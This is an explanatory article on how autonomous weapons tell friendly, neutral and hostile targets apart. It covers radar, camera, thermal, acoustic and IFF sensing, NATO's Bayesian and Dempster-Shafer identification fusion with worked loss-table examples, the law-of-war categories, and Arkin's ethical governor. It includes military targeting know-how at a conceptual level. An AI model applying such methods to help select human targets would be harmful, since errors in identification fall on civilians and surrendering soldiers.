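# Telling friendly, neutral and hostile targets apart by location, behaviour and possession: what autonomous weapons can and cannot sense

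## What a weapon has to tell apart and what its sensors measure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used limited kinds for decades. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) lists several, including the Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at them; the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until its sensor picks up a signal matching a stored one; and the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater for the sound of a submarine. Under the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which particular object it will strike, or exactly when and where. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people, apart from anti-personnel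 landmines. Some border "sentry guns" already picked out human targets automatically, but a person still had to authorise each shot.

A target's allegiance and its legal status both matter before anyone fires. Allegiance is whether a detected person or object is friendly, neutral or hostile to the side using the weapon. Legal status here means standing under the rule of distinction in the law of war, which allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Sensors measure echoes, light, heat, sound and radio signals, not allegiance or legal status, so a designer has to choose a measurable stand-in, called a proxy feature. The usual candidates are where something is, what it does and what it carries.

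### From detection to identification

Air defence shows the steps most clearly. Detection happens when a signal stands out from background noise. A more sensitive setting picks up fainter aircraft, but also more birds. Software then joins successive detections into a track, which represents a single object with a position, course and speed. Classification assigns the track to a type, such as fighter, airliner or helicopter. Identification assigns it an allegiance, although engineers who work on imaging sensors often use the word to mean naming the exact model of a tank. Before an attack, armed forces add positive identification, a final check that establishes to a stated level of certainty that the target is lawful.

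An error at one step in this chain carries over into later steps. If two aircraft cross and the software swaps their tracks, a correct identification made a minute earlier is now assigned to the wrong aircraft.

An autonomous weapon need not go through all the steps, but it must have a target profile, a stored description of a target type that it compares with its sensor data. Richard Moyes examined these profiles in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British non-profit. The simplest profile is a weight. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine at about 150 kilograms. Other weapons use the shape of an armoured vehicle's heat signature, the sound of a vessel or the radar signature of a missile. In Boulanin's terms, a mine follows a simple if-then rule, while most recognition software searches the raw data for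 patterns and compares them with stored examples. In both cases the weapon matches its data to a description, which the ICRC calls a "generalized proxy". An anti-personnel mine, for example, is meant for soldiers but responds to anything heavy enough.

### What each sensor measures

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds has made a 30-kilometre round trip from an object 15 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. The echo's strength is a weaker guide to what the object is, because it depends on shape, material and viewing angle as well as size.

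A camera records reflected light and is the best sensor for identifying flags, uniforms and painted markings, provided there is daylight, the air is clear and the object fills enough of the picture. A single camera measures direction well but distance badly. Thermal imagers record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which increases with temperature. They show a running engine or a human body clearly at night, but markings, which are much of what soldiers use to tell one army from another, mostly disappear because two colours of cloth or paint at the same temperature look much alike in infrared.

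Acoustic sensors measure pressure waves in air or water. Engines and propellers produce sound at characteristic frequencies, and several microphones spaced apart can show which direction the sound is coming from. Sound carries far underwater, so torpedoes and sea mines rely on it.

Radio receivers measure the frequency of transmitted signals, the length and rhythm of their pulses, and the direction they come from. Armed forces call receivers built for this purpose electronic support measures (ESM). They cannot detect an object that transmits nothing. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert–Smarandache Theory* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) describes the databases needed to get from a signal to an allegiance: one of known transmitters, one of which aircraft carry which equipment, and one of the nationality of those aircraft. The label "hostile" therefore comes from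 the third database rather than from the receiver's measurements, and it is reliable only if all three databases are accurate.

### Military labels and legal categories

NATO has a standard vocabulary for allegiance, and Pietkiewicz sets out the definitions. A *friend* belongs to or supports allied forces. A *hostile* is something whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate that it belongs to opposing forces or threatens friendly ones. A *neutral* is something whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces. *Suspect* is a weaker form of hostile, for things that may belong to the enemy or pose a threat. *Assumed friend* covers things that operators assume to be either friendly or neutral. *Unknown* is for a track that has been evaluated but fits none of the other labels. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology*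 (2014 edition, since superseded) has these six labels and adds *pending*, for tracks that still await evaluation.

The legal vocabulary comes mostly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Combatants are members of the armed forces, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Everyone outside the armed forces and certain associated groups is a civilian. A civilian loses protection from attack for as long as he or she participates directly in hostilities. A person *hors de combat* is out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, and an attacker must spare that person unless he or she commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The only objects an attacker may target are military objectives, and all other objects are civilian.

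These two vocabularies overlap a lot in a tank battle and much less elsewhere.

| Person or object | Likely military label | Legal category | Lawful to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy rifleman advancing | Hostile | Combatant | Yes |
| The same rifleman, clearly surrendering | Hostile (still belongs to opposing forces) | *Hors de combat* | No |
| Enemy army doctor treating the wounded | Hostile | Medical personnel | No |
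| Farmer shooting at a patrol | Hostile (poses a threat) | Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, while it lasts |
| Shell factory in enemy territory, owned by a firm from a neutral country | Neutral, if judged by its owner | Military objective | Yes, if its destruction offers a definite military advantage |
| Person nobody can place | Unknown | Civilian, by presumption | No |

Even where the answer is yes, the attacker must still take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians nearby. As the last row shows, military staff can leave a track as "unknown" and wait, but the Protocol has no such category for people. If there is doubt, a person counts as a civilian, though how much doubt this takes is disputed.

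Article 42 of the Protocol prohibits attacking a person who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress during the descent, but this protection does not extend to airborne troops. Both are enemies descending by parachute, so a radar or thermal imager would record much the same thing for each. A sensor might detect evidence of why they jumped, such as a burning aircraft or a large number of parachutes, but the weapon would need a target profile that included the surroundings as well as the falling person.

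### Location, behaviour and possession

Location is where a person or object is relative to a significant place, such as a front line, a base or an air corridor. Behaviour is what the person or object does over time, including how it moves and what it emits. Possession is what it carries, wears or uses. Each of these clues looks different on different targets.

| Clue | Person | Vehicle | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
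| Location | Inside a trench on the enemy's side | Parked in a military base | Far off the shipping lanes, close to a naval group |
| Behaviour | Crawling towards a guard post at night | Driving in a spaced column with tanks | Transmitting with a radar of a type that guides missiles |
| Possession | Carrying a rifle | Fitted with a machine gun | Missile launchers on deck |

These categories overlap somewhat. A ship's radar is a possession, but transmitting with it is behaviour. The difference matters for a weapon because it detects the two with different sensors. A camera might pick up the antenna, while a radio receiver would pick up only the signal.

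The legal test for objects is similar. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Important military powers, including the United States, have not joined the Protocol, but Sassòli and Cameron (2006) argue in *The Protection of Civilian Objects* that this definition binds all states as customary law.

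The resemblance comes partly from shared words, most clearly "location". Jes Rynkeby Knudsen, who heads the law department of the Danish Defence Command, traces the term's history in the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* (2024). The term refers to sites that matter in themselves, such as ground that an army must seize or must keep the enemy from crossing, and even a bare stretch of land can qualify. When location is used as a clue to allegiance, the place is instead evidence about something else in it. A mountain pass may be a military objective by location, but that does not make a shepherd walking through it an enemy.

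"Use" comes closer to behaviour and possession, since a truck that carries shells is contributing to military action. "Purpose" means intended future use, which no sensor measures. "Nature" means the kind of thing an object is, which recognition software is best suited to identifying. This helps explain why the ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, among other limits. The test applies only to objects, while a person's status depends on membership of a force, conduct and physical condition.

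Sassòli and Cameron recount that draft rules for air warfare in 1923 listed the permitted targets, including military depots, arms factories and transport lines in military use. The International Committee of the Red Cross attached another list to its draft rules of 1956. The states that wrote the Protocol chose a flexible definition instead, and Sassòli and Cameron defend that choice because it keeps people from assuming that certain objects can always be attacked and others never. On their reading, an object becomes a target through its use by the enemy or its potential use for the attacker, and it can stop being one. Even a tank is off limits if destroying it brings no military advantage at that moment. Sassòli and Cameron were not writing about target profiles, but a profile is much closer to the old lists. It can describe a tank, but the second half of the test, military advantage, depends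 on the attacker's plans and the state of the battle, so the people using the weapon have to judge it.

### Why silence does not prove an enemy

Engineers did build one system to establish allegiance directly, called IFF (identification friend or foe). It was a response to incidents early in the Second World War in which British and German defenders could not tell their own aircraft from the enemy's, because radar showed all aircraft as identical blips. A transmitter beside the radar sends a coded radio challenge. If the code is right, a transponder on the aircraft sends back a reply, which the operator's equipment links to the blip. NATO countries use the Mark XII system, whose military codes are encrypted and change regularly, so an enemy cannot easily produce a valid reply.

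A valid IFF reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence of anything. The aircraft may be hostile, but it may also be a light civilian plane without a transponder, an airliner whose civil transponder cannot answer a military challenge, or a friendly aircraft with a broken set or an expired code. Some crews have also had good reason not to reply. During the Second World War, British scientists built a device called Perfectos, which triggered the transponders on German aircraft so that British fighters could home in on the replies. The Germans used their sets much less once they realised this. A weapon whose profile treated silence as hostility would class neutral aircraft, and friendly ones that failed to reply, as hostile.

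### Kinds of error

A false alarm is a report of a target where none of that kind exists, and a miss is a failure to report one that does. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Article 36 points out that a very narrow profile may miss real targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough, while a crude one also matches things nobody meant to hit.

Misidentification means assigning a detected person or object to the wrong class, as opposed to failing to detect it. Labelling a civilian lorry as a tank is a misidentification, and for a weapon designed to attack tanks it is also a false alarm. Labelling an enemy bomber as an airliner is also a misidentification, but it has very different consequences.

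A weapon can also work exactly as its makers intended and still hit the wrong thing. An anti-vehicle mine triggered by weights above 150 kilograms can detonate under a bus, and a weapon that correctly identifies a tank can strike it while its crew is surrendering. Better sensors alone would not prevent these errors, because the target matches the weapon's profile in both cases, but the profile covers people and objects that the law does not allow an attacker to strike.

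How many of a profile's matches are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of each class among everything present, before any clue is considered. Suppose a profile for tanks wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in fifty. On a desert track where almost everything that moves is a tank, this hardly matters. On a ring road with a thousand civilian vehicles for every tank, the profile will match about twenty civilian vehicles for each tank present. Article 36 describes a similar case, a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander who wants to destroy enemy armour with it has to know that civilian engines also fit the profile and how many of them are on the road.

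## How separate clues are combined into friend, neutral or hostile

On a road with a thousand civilian vehicles for every tank, one matching clue is weak evidence that a vehicle is a tank. Several clues together can be much stronger evidence if each is given the right weight. NATO's standard method for weighing them is the Identification Data Combining Process, which takes reports from different sources about one object and recommends a label such as friend, neutral or hostile. The process is the subject of *STANAG 4162* (2009), an agreement between member states that existed in draft by 2000.

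The method was designed to advise people. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a prototype, adapted to a German air defence control centre, that gave operators a recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018), Bodenmüller writes that reconnaissance aircraft and several naval and ground-based air defence systems already used the method, and that his employer, Airbus, had extended it to more kinds of sensor. In both accounts the result goes to an operator. An autonomous weapon that combined several clues would have to do much the same arithmetic, but it would fire without anyone checking the result.

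### From a sensor report to an allegiance

The software first matches each report to a track. It then reduces the report to a declaration, which is one of a fixed list of outputs the source can give. For an IFF set, the list might be "valid reply" and "no reply". Ziegler's *Objektcharakterisierung im heterogenen Sensorverbund* gives the example of a radar that can tell wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, so its declarations are "wheeled" and "tracked".

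Next comes the likelihood, the probability of seeing a given clue if the object belongs to a given class. For every source, engineers prepare a source probability matrix, a table of how often the source makes each declaration about each kind of object. With invented figures, the radar's might look like this:

| Declaration | Vehicle has tracks | Vehicle has wheels |
|---|---|---|
| "Tracked" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
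| "Wheeled" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the radar declares "tracked", the software picks out the top row, (0.9, 0.1), which is the likelihood vector. In general, for a declaration D and object properties O₁ to Oₙ:

likelihood vector = ( p(D | O₁), p(D | O₂), …, p(D | Oₙ) )

The vertical bar means "given". The 0.9 is the probability that the radar declares "tracked" given that the vehicle has tracks. It is not the probability that this vehicle has tracks, which also depends on how common tracked vehicles are. Ziegler's own matrix has more columns, because the radar's performance might depend on whether the tracks are metal, plastic or coated metal.

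Under the standard, systems exchange these vectors rather than final classifications. Bodenmüller explains that a ship that receives only the word "hostile" from another ship cannot judge the evidence for it.

Having tracks is still only a proxy feature. To get to allegiance, the software uses a second table, the mapping matrix, which records how common each property is within each class. For a class B, such as enemy military or neutral civilian, the calculation is:

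p(D | B) = Σ p(D | O) × p(O | B), added up over all the properties O

Suppose 60% of enemy military vehicles in the area have tracks, and 5% of neutral civilian vehicles do, mostly bulldozers and excavators. The probability that the radar declares "tracked" is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for an enemy vehicle and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 for a neutral one. The radar is nine times as likely to declare "tracked" for a tracked vehicle as for a wheeled one, but only about four times as likely for an enemy vehicle as for a neutral one. A better radar would help somewhat, but even a perfect one could not fully separate enemies from neutrals, because some bulldozers have tracks and some enemy lorries do not. The figures in the mapping matrix come from knowledge of who drives what in the area, and they go out of date when that changes.

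### Multiplying the clues and adding the base rate

Now all the sources refer to the same classes, and the software can multiply their likelihoods:

p(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ | B) = p(D₁ | B) × p(D₂ | B) × … × p(Dₙ | B)

Bayes' theorem then brings in the base rate, p(B). NATO calls the planners' estimate of the base rates the force mix ratio.

p(B | D₁, …, Dₙ) = p(D₁, …, Dₙ | B) × p(B) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all classes)

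The division makes the probabilities add up to one. Bodenmüller's system also checks for contradictions. It warns the operator if one source makes a class very likely while another makes it very unlikely, or if the combined evidence points to a class that hardly anyone expected to find there.

In an invented example, a camera detects a person at night in an area where an armed group often plants roadside bombs. The person is digging beside the road and holding a long object in one hand.

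| | Hostile | Neutral | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Likelihood of being in the zone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of digging by the road | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of a long object in hand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Product of the four | 0.0072 | 0.00081 | 0.000525 |
| Resulting probability | 84.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |

The zone alone raises the probability of "hostile" from 5% to about 12%. Adding the digging raises it to about 58%, and adding the long object raises it to about 84%. Digging contributes the most because hostile people are ten times as likely as neutral ones to do it. The long object distinguishes hostile people from neutral ones quite well, but friendly people are slightly more likely than hostile ones to carry such an object, since friendly soldiers carry rifles too.

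If only 1% of the people are hostile and 94% are neutral, the probability of "hostile" falls to about 51%, even though the camera records the same scene. Lowering the estimated share of hostile people by four percentage points turns a fairly strong case into roughly even odds, and that estimate probably comes from patchy intelligence. The same problem affects any search for a rare kind of person in a large population, including the US National Security Agency's attempt to pick out suspected couriers from Pakistani phone records.

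If an analyst estimates the base rate of hostile people from those found in the zone, that rate already accounts for location. Multiplying it by the zone likelihoods as well would count the same clue twice.

### When one clue predicts another

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that within each class, seeing one clue does not change the chance of seeing another. Stroscher and Schneider rely on this assumption when they combine sources. Ziegler acknowledges that a related assumption, that each source's evidence can be interpreted separately, sometimes fails in practice.

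It fails badly in the roadside case, because people who dig usually have something to dig with. The table gives 0.1 as the likelihood that a neutral person has a long object in hand, which may well be right for neutral people in general but is too low for those who are digging. If 90% of them carry a long tool, the multiplier should be 0.9, and the product for "neutral" rises from 0.00081 to 0.00729. At the original base rates, the probability of "hostile" then drops from 84% to about 48%, slightly below "neutral" at about 49%.

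That correction does not change the hostile and friendly figures, although hostile people also need tools to dig. If diggers of all three classes carried long objects equally often, seeing one would not help tell the classes apart, and the probability of "hostile" would return to 58%, its value before the object was considered.

Ziegler proposes treating dependent sources as one "combined source" with a joint interpretation, and *STANAG 4162* has a chapter on fusing dependent sources. This can require much more data than treating the sources as independent. Ten independent yes-or-no clues require ten likelihoods for each class. If any clue might depend on any other, a complete table has 1,024 combinations per class, most of them too rare for anyone to have observed them often enough to estimate their likelihoods.

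Clues can also depend on each other because they share a source. Ralston (1999) points out in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* that an identification received over a command network may itself rest on an earlier sighting or electronic check. If so, a local observer who adds a similar check is partly repeating old evidence. Ralston also used made-up performance figures to calculate how much extra sensors could help. With four sensors set to label half of all hostile aircraft "hostile", about 1% of friendly aircraft got the same label. With seven sensors, the share fell to about 0.2%. None of the added sensors was especially good, and the improvement depended on assuming that all seven were independent.

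### From a probability to a recommendation

A probability of 84% does not by itself tell anyone what to do. For that, the process uses a loss table, which gives the cost of each possible decision for each possible true class. The software weights the losses by the probabilities:

risk of a decision = Σ (loss if the true class is B) × p(B | D₁, …, Dₙ), added up over all the classes B

It then recommends the decision with the lowest risk. In the NATO process the decisions are labels, such as "suspect" or "hostile", but the principle is easier to see with two actions:

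| | Hostile | Neutral | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Hold fire | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the roadside digger, who is 84% likely to be hostile, attacking has a risk of 0.095 × 20 + 0.062 × 50, or about 5.0. Holding fire has a risk of 0.844 × 5, or about 4.2, so it is the better choice. More than half of the risk of attacking comes from the 6% chance that the person is friendly.

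Stroscher and Schneider call for a separate table for each combination of circumstances. Bodenmüller suggests that the table might switch, for example, when the alert state rises from peace to tension or when the target enters a safety zone that a unit keeps around itself for self-defence. Suppose the digger is now close to a base, and the loss from sparing an enemy rises from 5 to 10. The risk of holding fire doubles to about 8.4 while the risk of attacking stays at 5.0, so the recommendation changes to attack.

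There is no new evidence about the digger, so the probability of "hostile" is still 84%, and the probability of killing someone who is neutral or friendly is still 16%. Location can therefore change the outcome without being evidence of allegiance. An airliner that strays into a warship's safety zone because of a navigation error may be classed as "hostile" because failing to identify a hostile aircraft would now do more harm. Operators can allow for this if they know that the table has changed, but if they see only the word "hostile", they may well take it for a finding about the aircraft.

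Ralston shows how losses and base rates together set the standard of proof. In the two-action case, and assuming for simplicity that everyone is either friendly or hostile, attacking is the cheaper choice only if:

p(clues | hostile) ÷ p(clues | friendly) > (base rate of friends ÷ base rate of hostiles) × (loss from attacking a friend ÷ loss from sparing an enemy)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the clues favour "hostile". Ralston's example uses four sources of information on aircraft (IFF, visual observation, automatic recognition and a data network), which can produce 54 combinations of outputs. With 90% of aircraft friendly and the penalties he chose, the likelihood ratio had to exceed 81 to justify the label "hostile". About 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones got that label.

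He then raised the share of friendly aircraft to 99%, which he thought might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. That multiplies the required ratio by eleven, to 891. The strongest evidence that an aircraft is hostile, no IFF reply and enemy indications from the other three sources, gives a ratio of only 270. No way of combining these four sources would have justified an attack, so the policy with the lowest expected loss was never to declare any aircraft hostile.

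The calculation needs accurate figures for sensor performance, which Ralston expected to be the hardest part to get. He suggested that a panel of experts could estimate them until someone ran proper tests. He thought the costs would always depend partly on commanders' judgment. With an autonomous weapon, commanders would have to make that judgment before launch, for circumstances they can only guess at.

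The choice of columns matters as much as the numbers in them. A soldier who is surrendering still falls under "hostile", where the loss from attacking is zero. To protect that soldier, designers would have to add a class for people *hors de combat* and find a clue to that status that a sensor can measure.

### Leaving some belief unassigned

Bayesian fusion spreads all its probability over the listed classes, even when the evidence is weak. Some engineers prefer Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, illustrates the difference with an example in which the evidence points to a group of aircraft types but not to any one of them. A Bayesian would divide the weight equally among the types, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory assigns it to the group as a whole without specifying how to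 divide it.

The theory assigns a mass, m, to sets of classes, and the masses add up to one. Mass on the set of all classes represents plain ignorance. Two numbers then describe each class or group of classes A:

belief(A) = the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A

plausibility(A) = the total mass on sets that overlap with A

Belief is the support that counts for A and nothing else, while plausibility also includes everything that is merely compatible with A. The probability lies somewhere between them. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses and giving each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

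m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) ÷ (1 − K), added up over all pairs A and B whose overlap is exactly C

K, the conflict, is the total of the products for pairs of sets with no class in common. Suppose a camera detects a rifle, which puts 0.6 on "hostile or friendly" and leaves 0.4 unassigned. The person is far beyond any friendly patrol, which puts 0.5 on "hostile or neutral" and leaves 0.5 unassigned. The only class in both groups is "hostile", which receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Its plausibility is 1 because neither clue rules it out. The probability of "hostile" could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%, a range that a single figure would hide.

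But eventually someone has to decide what the target is, which usually means turning the masses back into probabilities. Sudano (2015) compares several ways to do this in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* ("pignistic" comes from the Latin for a bet). His example has four classes, including "unknown", and two-thirds of the mass is on groups of classes rather than single ones. The simplest method splits each group's mass equally among its members. Another, which he calls self-consistent, gives more to the members that are already more likely.

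| Class | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, equal split | Probability, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.398 | 0.542 |
| Neutral | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.343 | 0.387 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.153 | 0.032 |
| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.039 |

Sudano imagines a display that shows the operator every class with a probability above 4.55%. The display includes "hostile" if ambiguous evidence is split equally between the classes, but not if the same evidence is divided by the self-consistent method. So a system using the theory can postpone guessing how to divide ambiguous evidence, but it has to guess before it acts.

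Dempster's rule can also go wrong when sources conflict. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, works through a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a migraine and gives 1% to a stroke. Another is 99% sure of allergies and also gives 1% to a stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule and Bayesian fusion both make it certain. Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, a variant that skips the division by 1 − K and so gives 0.01% to a stroke and 99.99% to "none of the above".

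This is a useful warning for target identification, where an object may belong to a type that nobody put in the database. It is a weaker argument against Bayesian fusion than it looks, because the absurd result depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given it 1% and lowered their own preferred diagnosis to 98%, Bayesian fusion would put the probability of a stroke at about half a percent. Designers can avoid this result by never entering a zero in a likelihood table for anything that is possible.

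Farrell's method also deals with swapped tracks. When an enemy aircraft and a civilian one come too close to tell apart, it gives both tracks the same ambiguous identity. If later evidence shows that one is the civilian, the software can infer that the other is the enemy. This saves time, but any error in the original identifications or the new evidence carries over to the identification of the other aircraft, which no sensor has re-examined.

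Peri reports a small simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that compared how well a Bayesian and a Dempster-Shafer classifier could tell apart four targets that gave off signals in overlapping ranges. In some runs, the engineers deliberately gave the classifiers wrong assumptions about how the signals varied. After five samples, the Bayesian classifier was right 70% of the time on average, and the Dempster-Shafer classifier 58%. But the Bayesian classifier's accuracy varied by 36 percentage points depending on whether its assumptions were correct, compared with 19 for Dempster-Shafer. When the engineers assigned the masses differently, the two did equally well with correct assumptions, and Dempster-Shafer did slightly better with wrong ones. How engineers set up each method seems to matter at least as much as which one they choose.

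### A 2026 test on simulated aircraft

The Dempster-Shafer approach is still in use. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, July 2026) applies it to a combat aircraft that meets one unknown aircraft or missile. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work. No suitable public data existed, so the researchers simulated 500 flights for each of eight types of target, including fighters, bombers, airliners, helicopters and missiles. Each flight lasted 20 seconds, and the software judged it one second at a time.

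Three machine-learning classifiers estimated aircraft type from movement and radar echo, and each was right 74% to 81% of the time on its own. The system converted each classifier's output into masses, left unassigned a share equal to that classifier's overall error rate, and combined the results across classifiers and over time. When it could not separate two types, it could output a pair, such as "bomber or airliner" or "military or civilian helicopter". Accuracy rose to 88%, compared with 85% for the ordinary version of Dempster's rule.

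An answer of "bomber or airliner" counts as correct if the target is either one. The researchers allow this because admitting doubt is better for a pilot than guessing wrong, but the answer doesn't settle whether the target is military or civilian. The simulation made the two hard to separate by giving both the same speed range of 75 to 105 metres a second, less than half of an airliner's normal cruising speed.

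The system classified each target's intent as hostile, suspicious or non-hostile, and was right 93% of the time. Bhutia and colleagues defined a target as attacking if it was closing in with its nose towards the observer, with an extra condition for targets coming from behind. They labelled attacking fighters hostile and attacking airliners suspicious. The classifier's inputs included how often the target met these same conditions, so the 93% mostly measures how well the software recovered the researchers' own rules from the simulated data. There was no class for friends, so a friendly fighter that turned towards the observer would have counted as hostile. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model deception or more than one target at a time.

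A simple decision tree that judged each second separately also scored 93%. Adding the ordinary Dempster's rule to combine evidence over time lowered that to 85%, because targets sometimes switched between attacking and not attacking in mid-flight, and the rule still counted evidence from before the switch. Bhutia and colleagues then discarded the accumulated evidence whenever new evidence differed from it too much. That brought the score back to 93%, no higher than the tree alone, although the system gave its correct answers with greater confidence.

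### When a confidence score is a probability

Greater confidence at the same accuracy is an improvement only if the confidence is justified. A neural network that classifies images typically ends by converting its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, and Bodenmüller feeds the output of his image-recognition software directly into the fusion step, reasoning that it is already a probability distribution over types.

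Scores that add up to one must also be calibrated before they can be read as probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 90% of the objects the network scores as 0.9 "tank" are tanks. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and a network can be right most of the time but still be far too confident.

When a fusion system combines clues, the errors from overconfidence multiply. A network choosing between "rifle" and "tool" might give "rifle" a score of 0.99 in cases where it is right only 90% of the time. If the fusion software accepts that score, it treats the clue as 99-to-1 evidence when the true figure is 9 to 1. If 1% of the people in view have rifles and the rest have tools, the software will put the probability of a rifle at 50%, when it should be about 8%. This clue overstates the evidence by a factor of 11, so two independent clues with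 the same fault would overstate it by a factor of 121.

The fusion step can also apply two base rates where it should apply one. A classifier estimates the probability of a class given the image, but fusion needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the clue given the class. The two are proportional only if the training images included equal numbers of each class. If 90% of them showed tanks, the classifier's scores already contain a 90% base rate for tanks, and bringing in the force mix would add a second. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each score by that class's share of the training images before fusing it.

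To calibrate the network, engineers run it on labelled images it has not seen, group the results by score, and compare each group's average score with how often the network was right. If the scores are too high, a common fix is to divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into scores, which lowers the scores without changing the network's first choice. The correction holds only for conditions similar to those in the labelled images, and recognition software often makes more mistakes in the field than in tests.

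The NATO process could also treat a neural network's top answer as a declaration like any other. Engineers would measure how often the network outputs "tank" when shown tanks, lorries and buses, and put those figures in a source probability matrix. This loses some information, since a low-confidence "tank" counts as much as a high-confidence one. But the numbers being multiplied would come from tests of the network rather than from its own confidence scores.

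## Three views on what a weapon can be trusted to identify

Tests can measure how often a network mistakes a lorry for a tank. People still have to decide whether that error rate is low enough to let a weapon fire on the network's classification, and whether any set of measurements is enough when the target is a person. Engineers, lawyers and campaigners have argued about this since the 2000s. Some think machines could identify lawful targets at least as well as soldiers do. Others would trust them only to identify certain military objects in places without civilians. The most sceptical hold that no sensor measurement can establish whom an attacker may lawfully kill.

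### The case that machines could do better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, begins his argument with human failings. In his contribution to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the record of an expert meeting, he writes that soldiers have always committed atrocities and that neither law nor better training has ended them. Much of his argument is about cruelty and panic, but part of it is about identifying targets.

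His main point there is that a machine does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car contains a bomb may die waiting to find out. A robot can wait, and if the car explodes, the army loses a robot. In a loss table, the loss from sparing an enemy is therefore smaller. This advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people, such as soldiers in a barracks that the car could reach.

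Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine more sources of information in less time. He thinks they can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacker. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending towards them. A machine would probably not have misread its own altitude data. But climbing does not prove that an aircraft is an airliner, so the incident does not show that a machine would have identified it correctly.

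### How Arkin's ethical governor permits or withholds fire

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues, with US Army funding, built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It blocks the attack unless it passes four checks.

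1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. The certainty must reach a threshold, τ, which people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may not fire, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor turns incoming data into statements such as "target is near a medical facility" and compares them with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and others from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. A single match blocks the attack.
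3. **Obligations.** At least one rule must positively require an attack on this kind of target, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none does, the robot continues its mission without firing.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

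The researchers tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

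Both scenarios began with a correct identification. The researchers called accurate discrimination between targets a major assumption of their work, so the simulations tested whether software can apply rules to a correctly labelled target, not whether a robot can work out the label. If the perception software had mistaken ordinary mourners at the funeral for soldiers, the cemetery would still have protected them, but in an open field inside the same zone the mistake could have passed every check. Nothing in the governor corrects overconfidence in the perception system, because the governor takes λ as an input.

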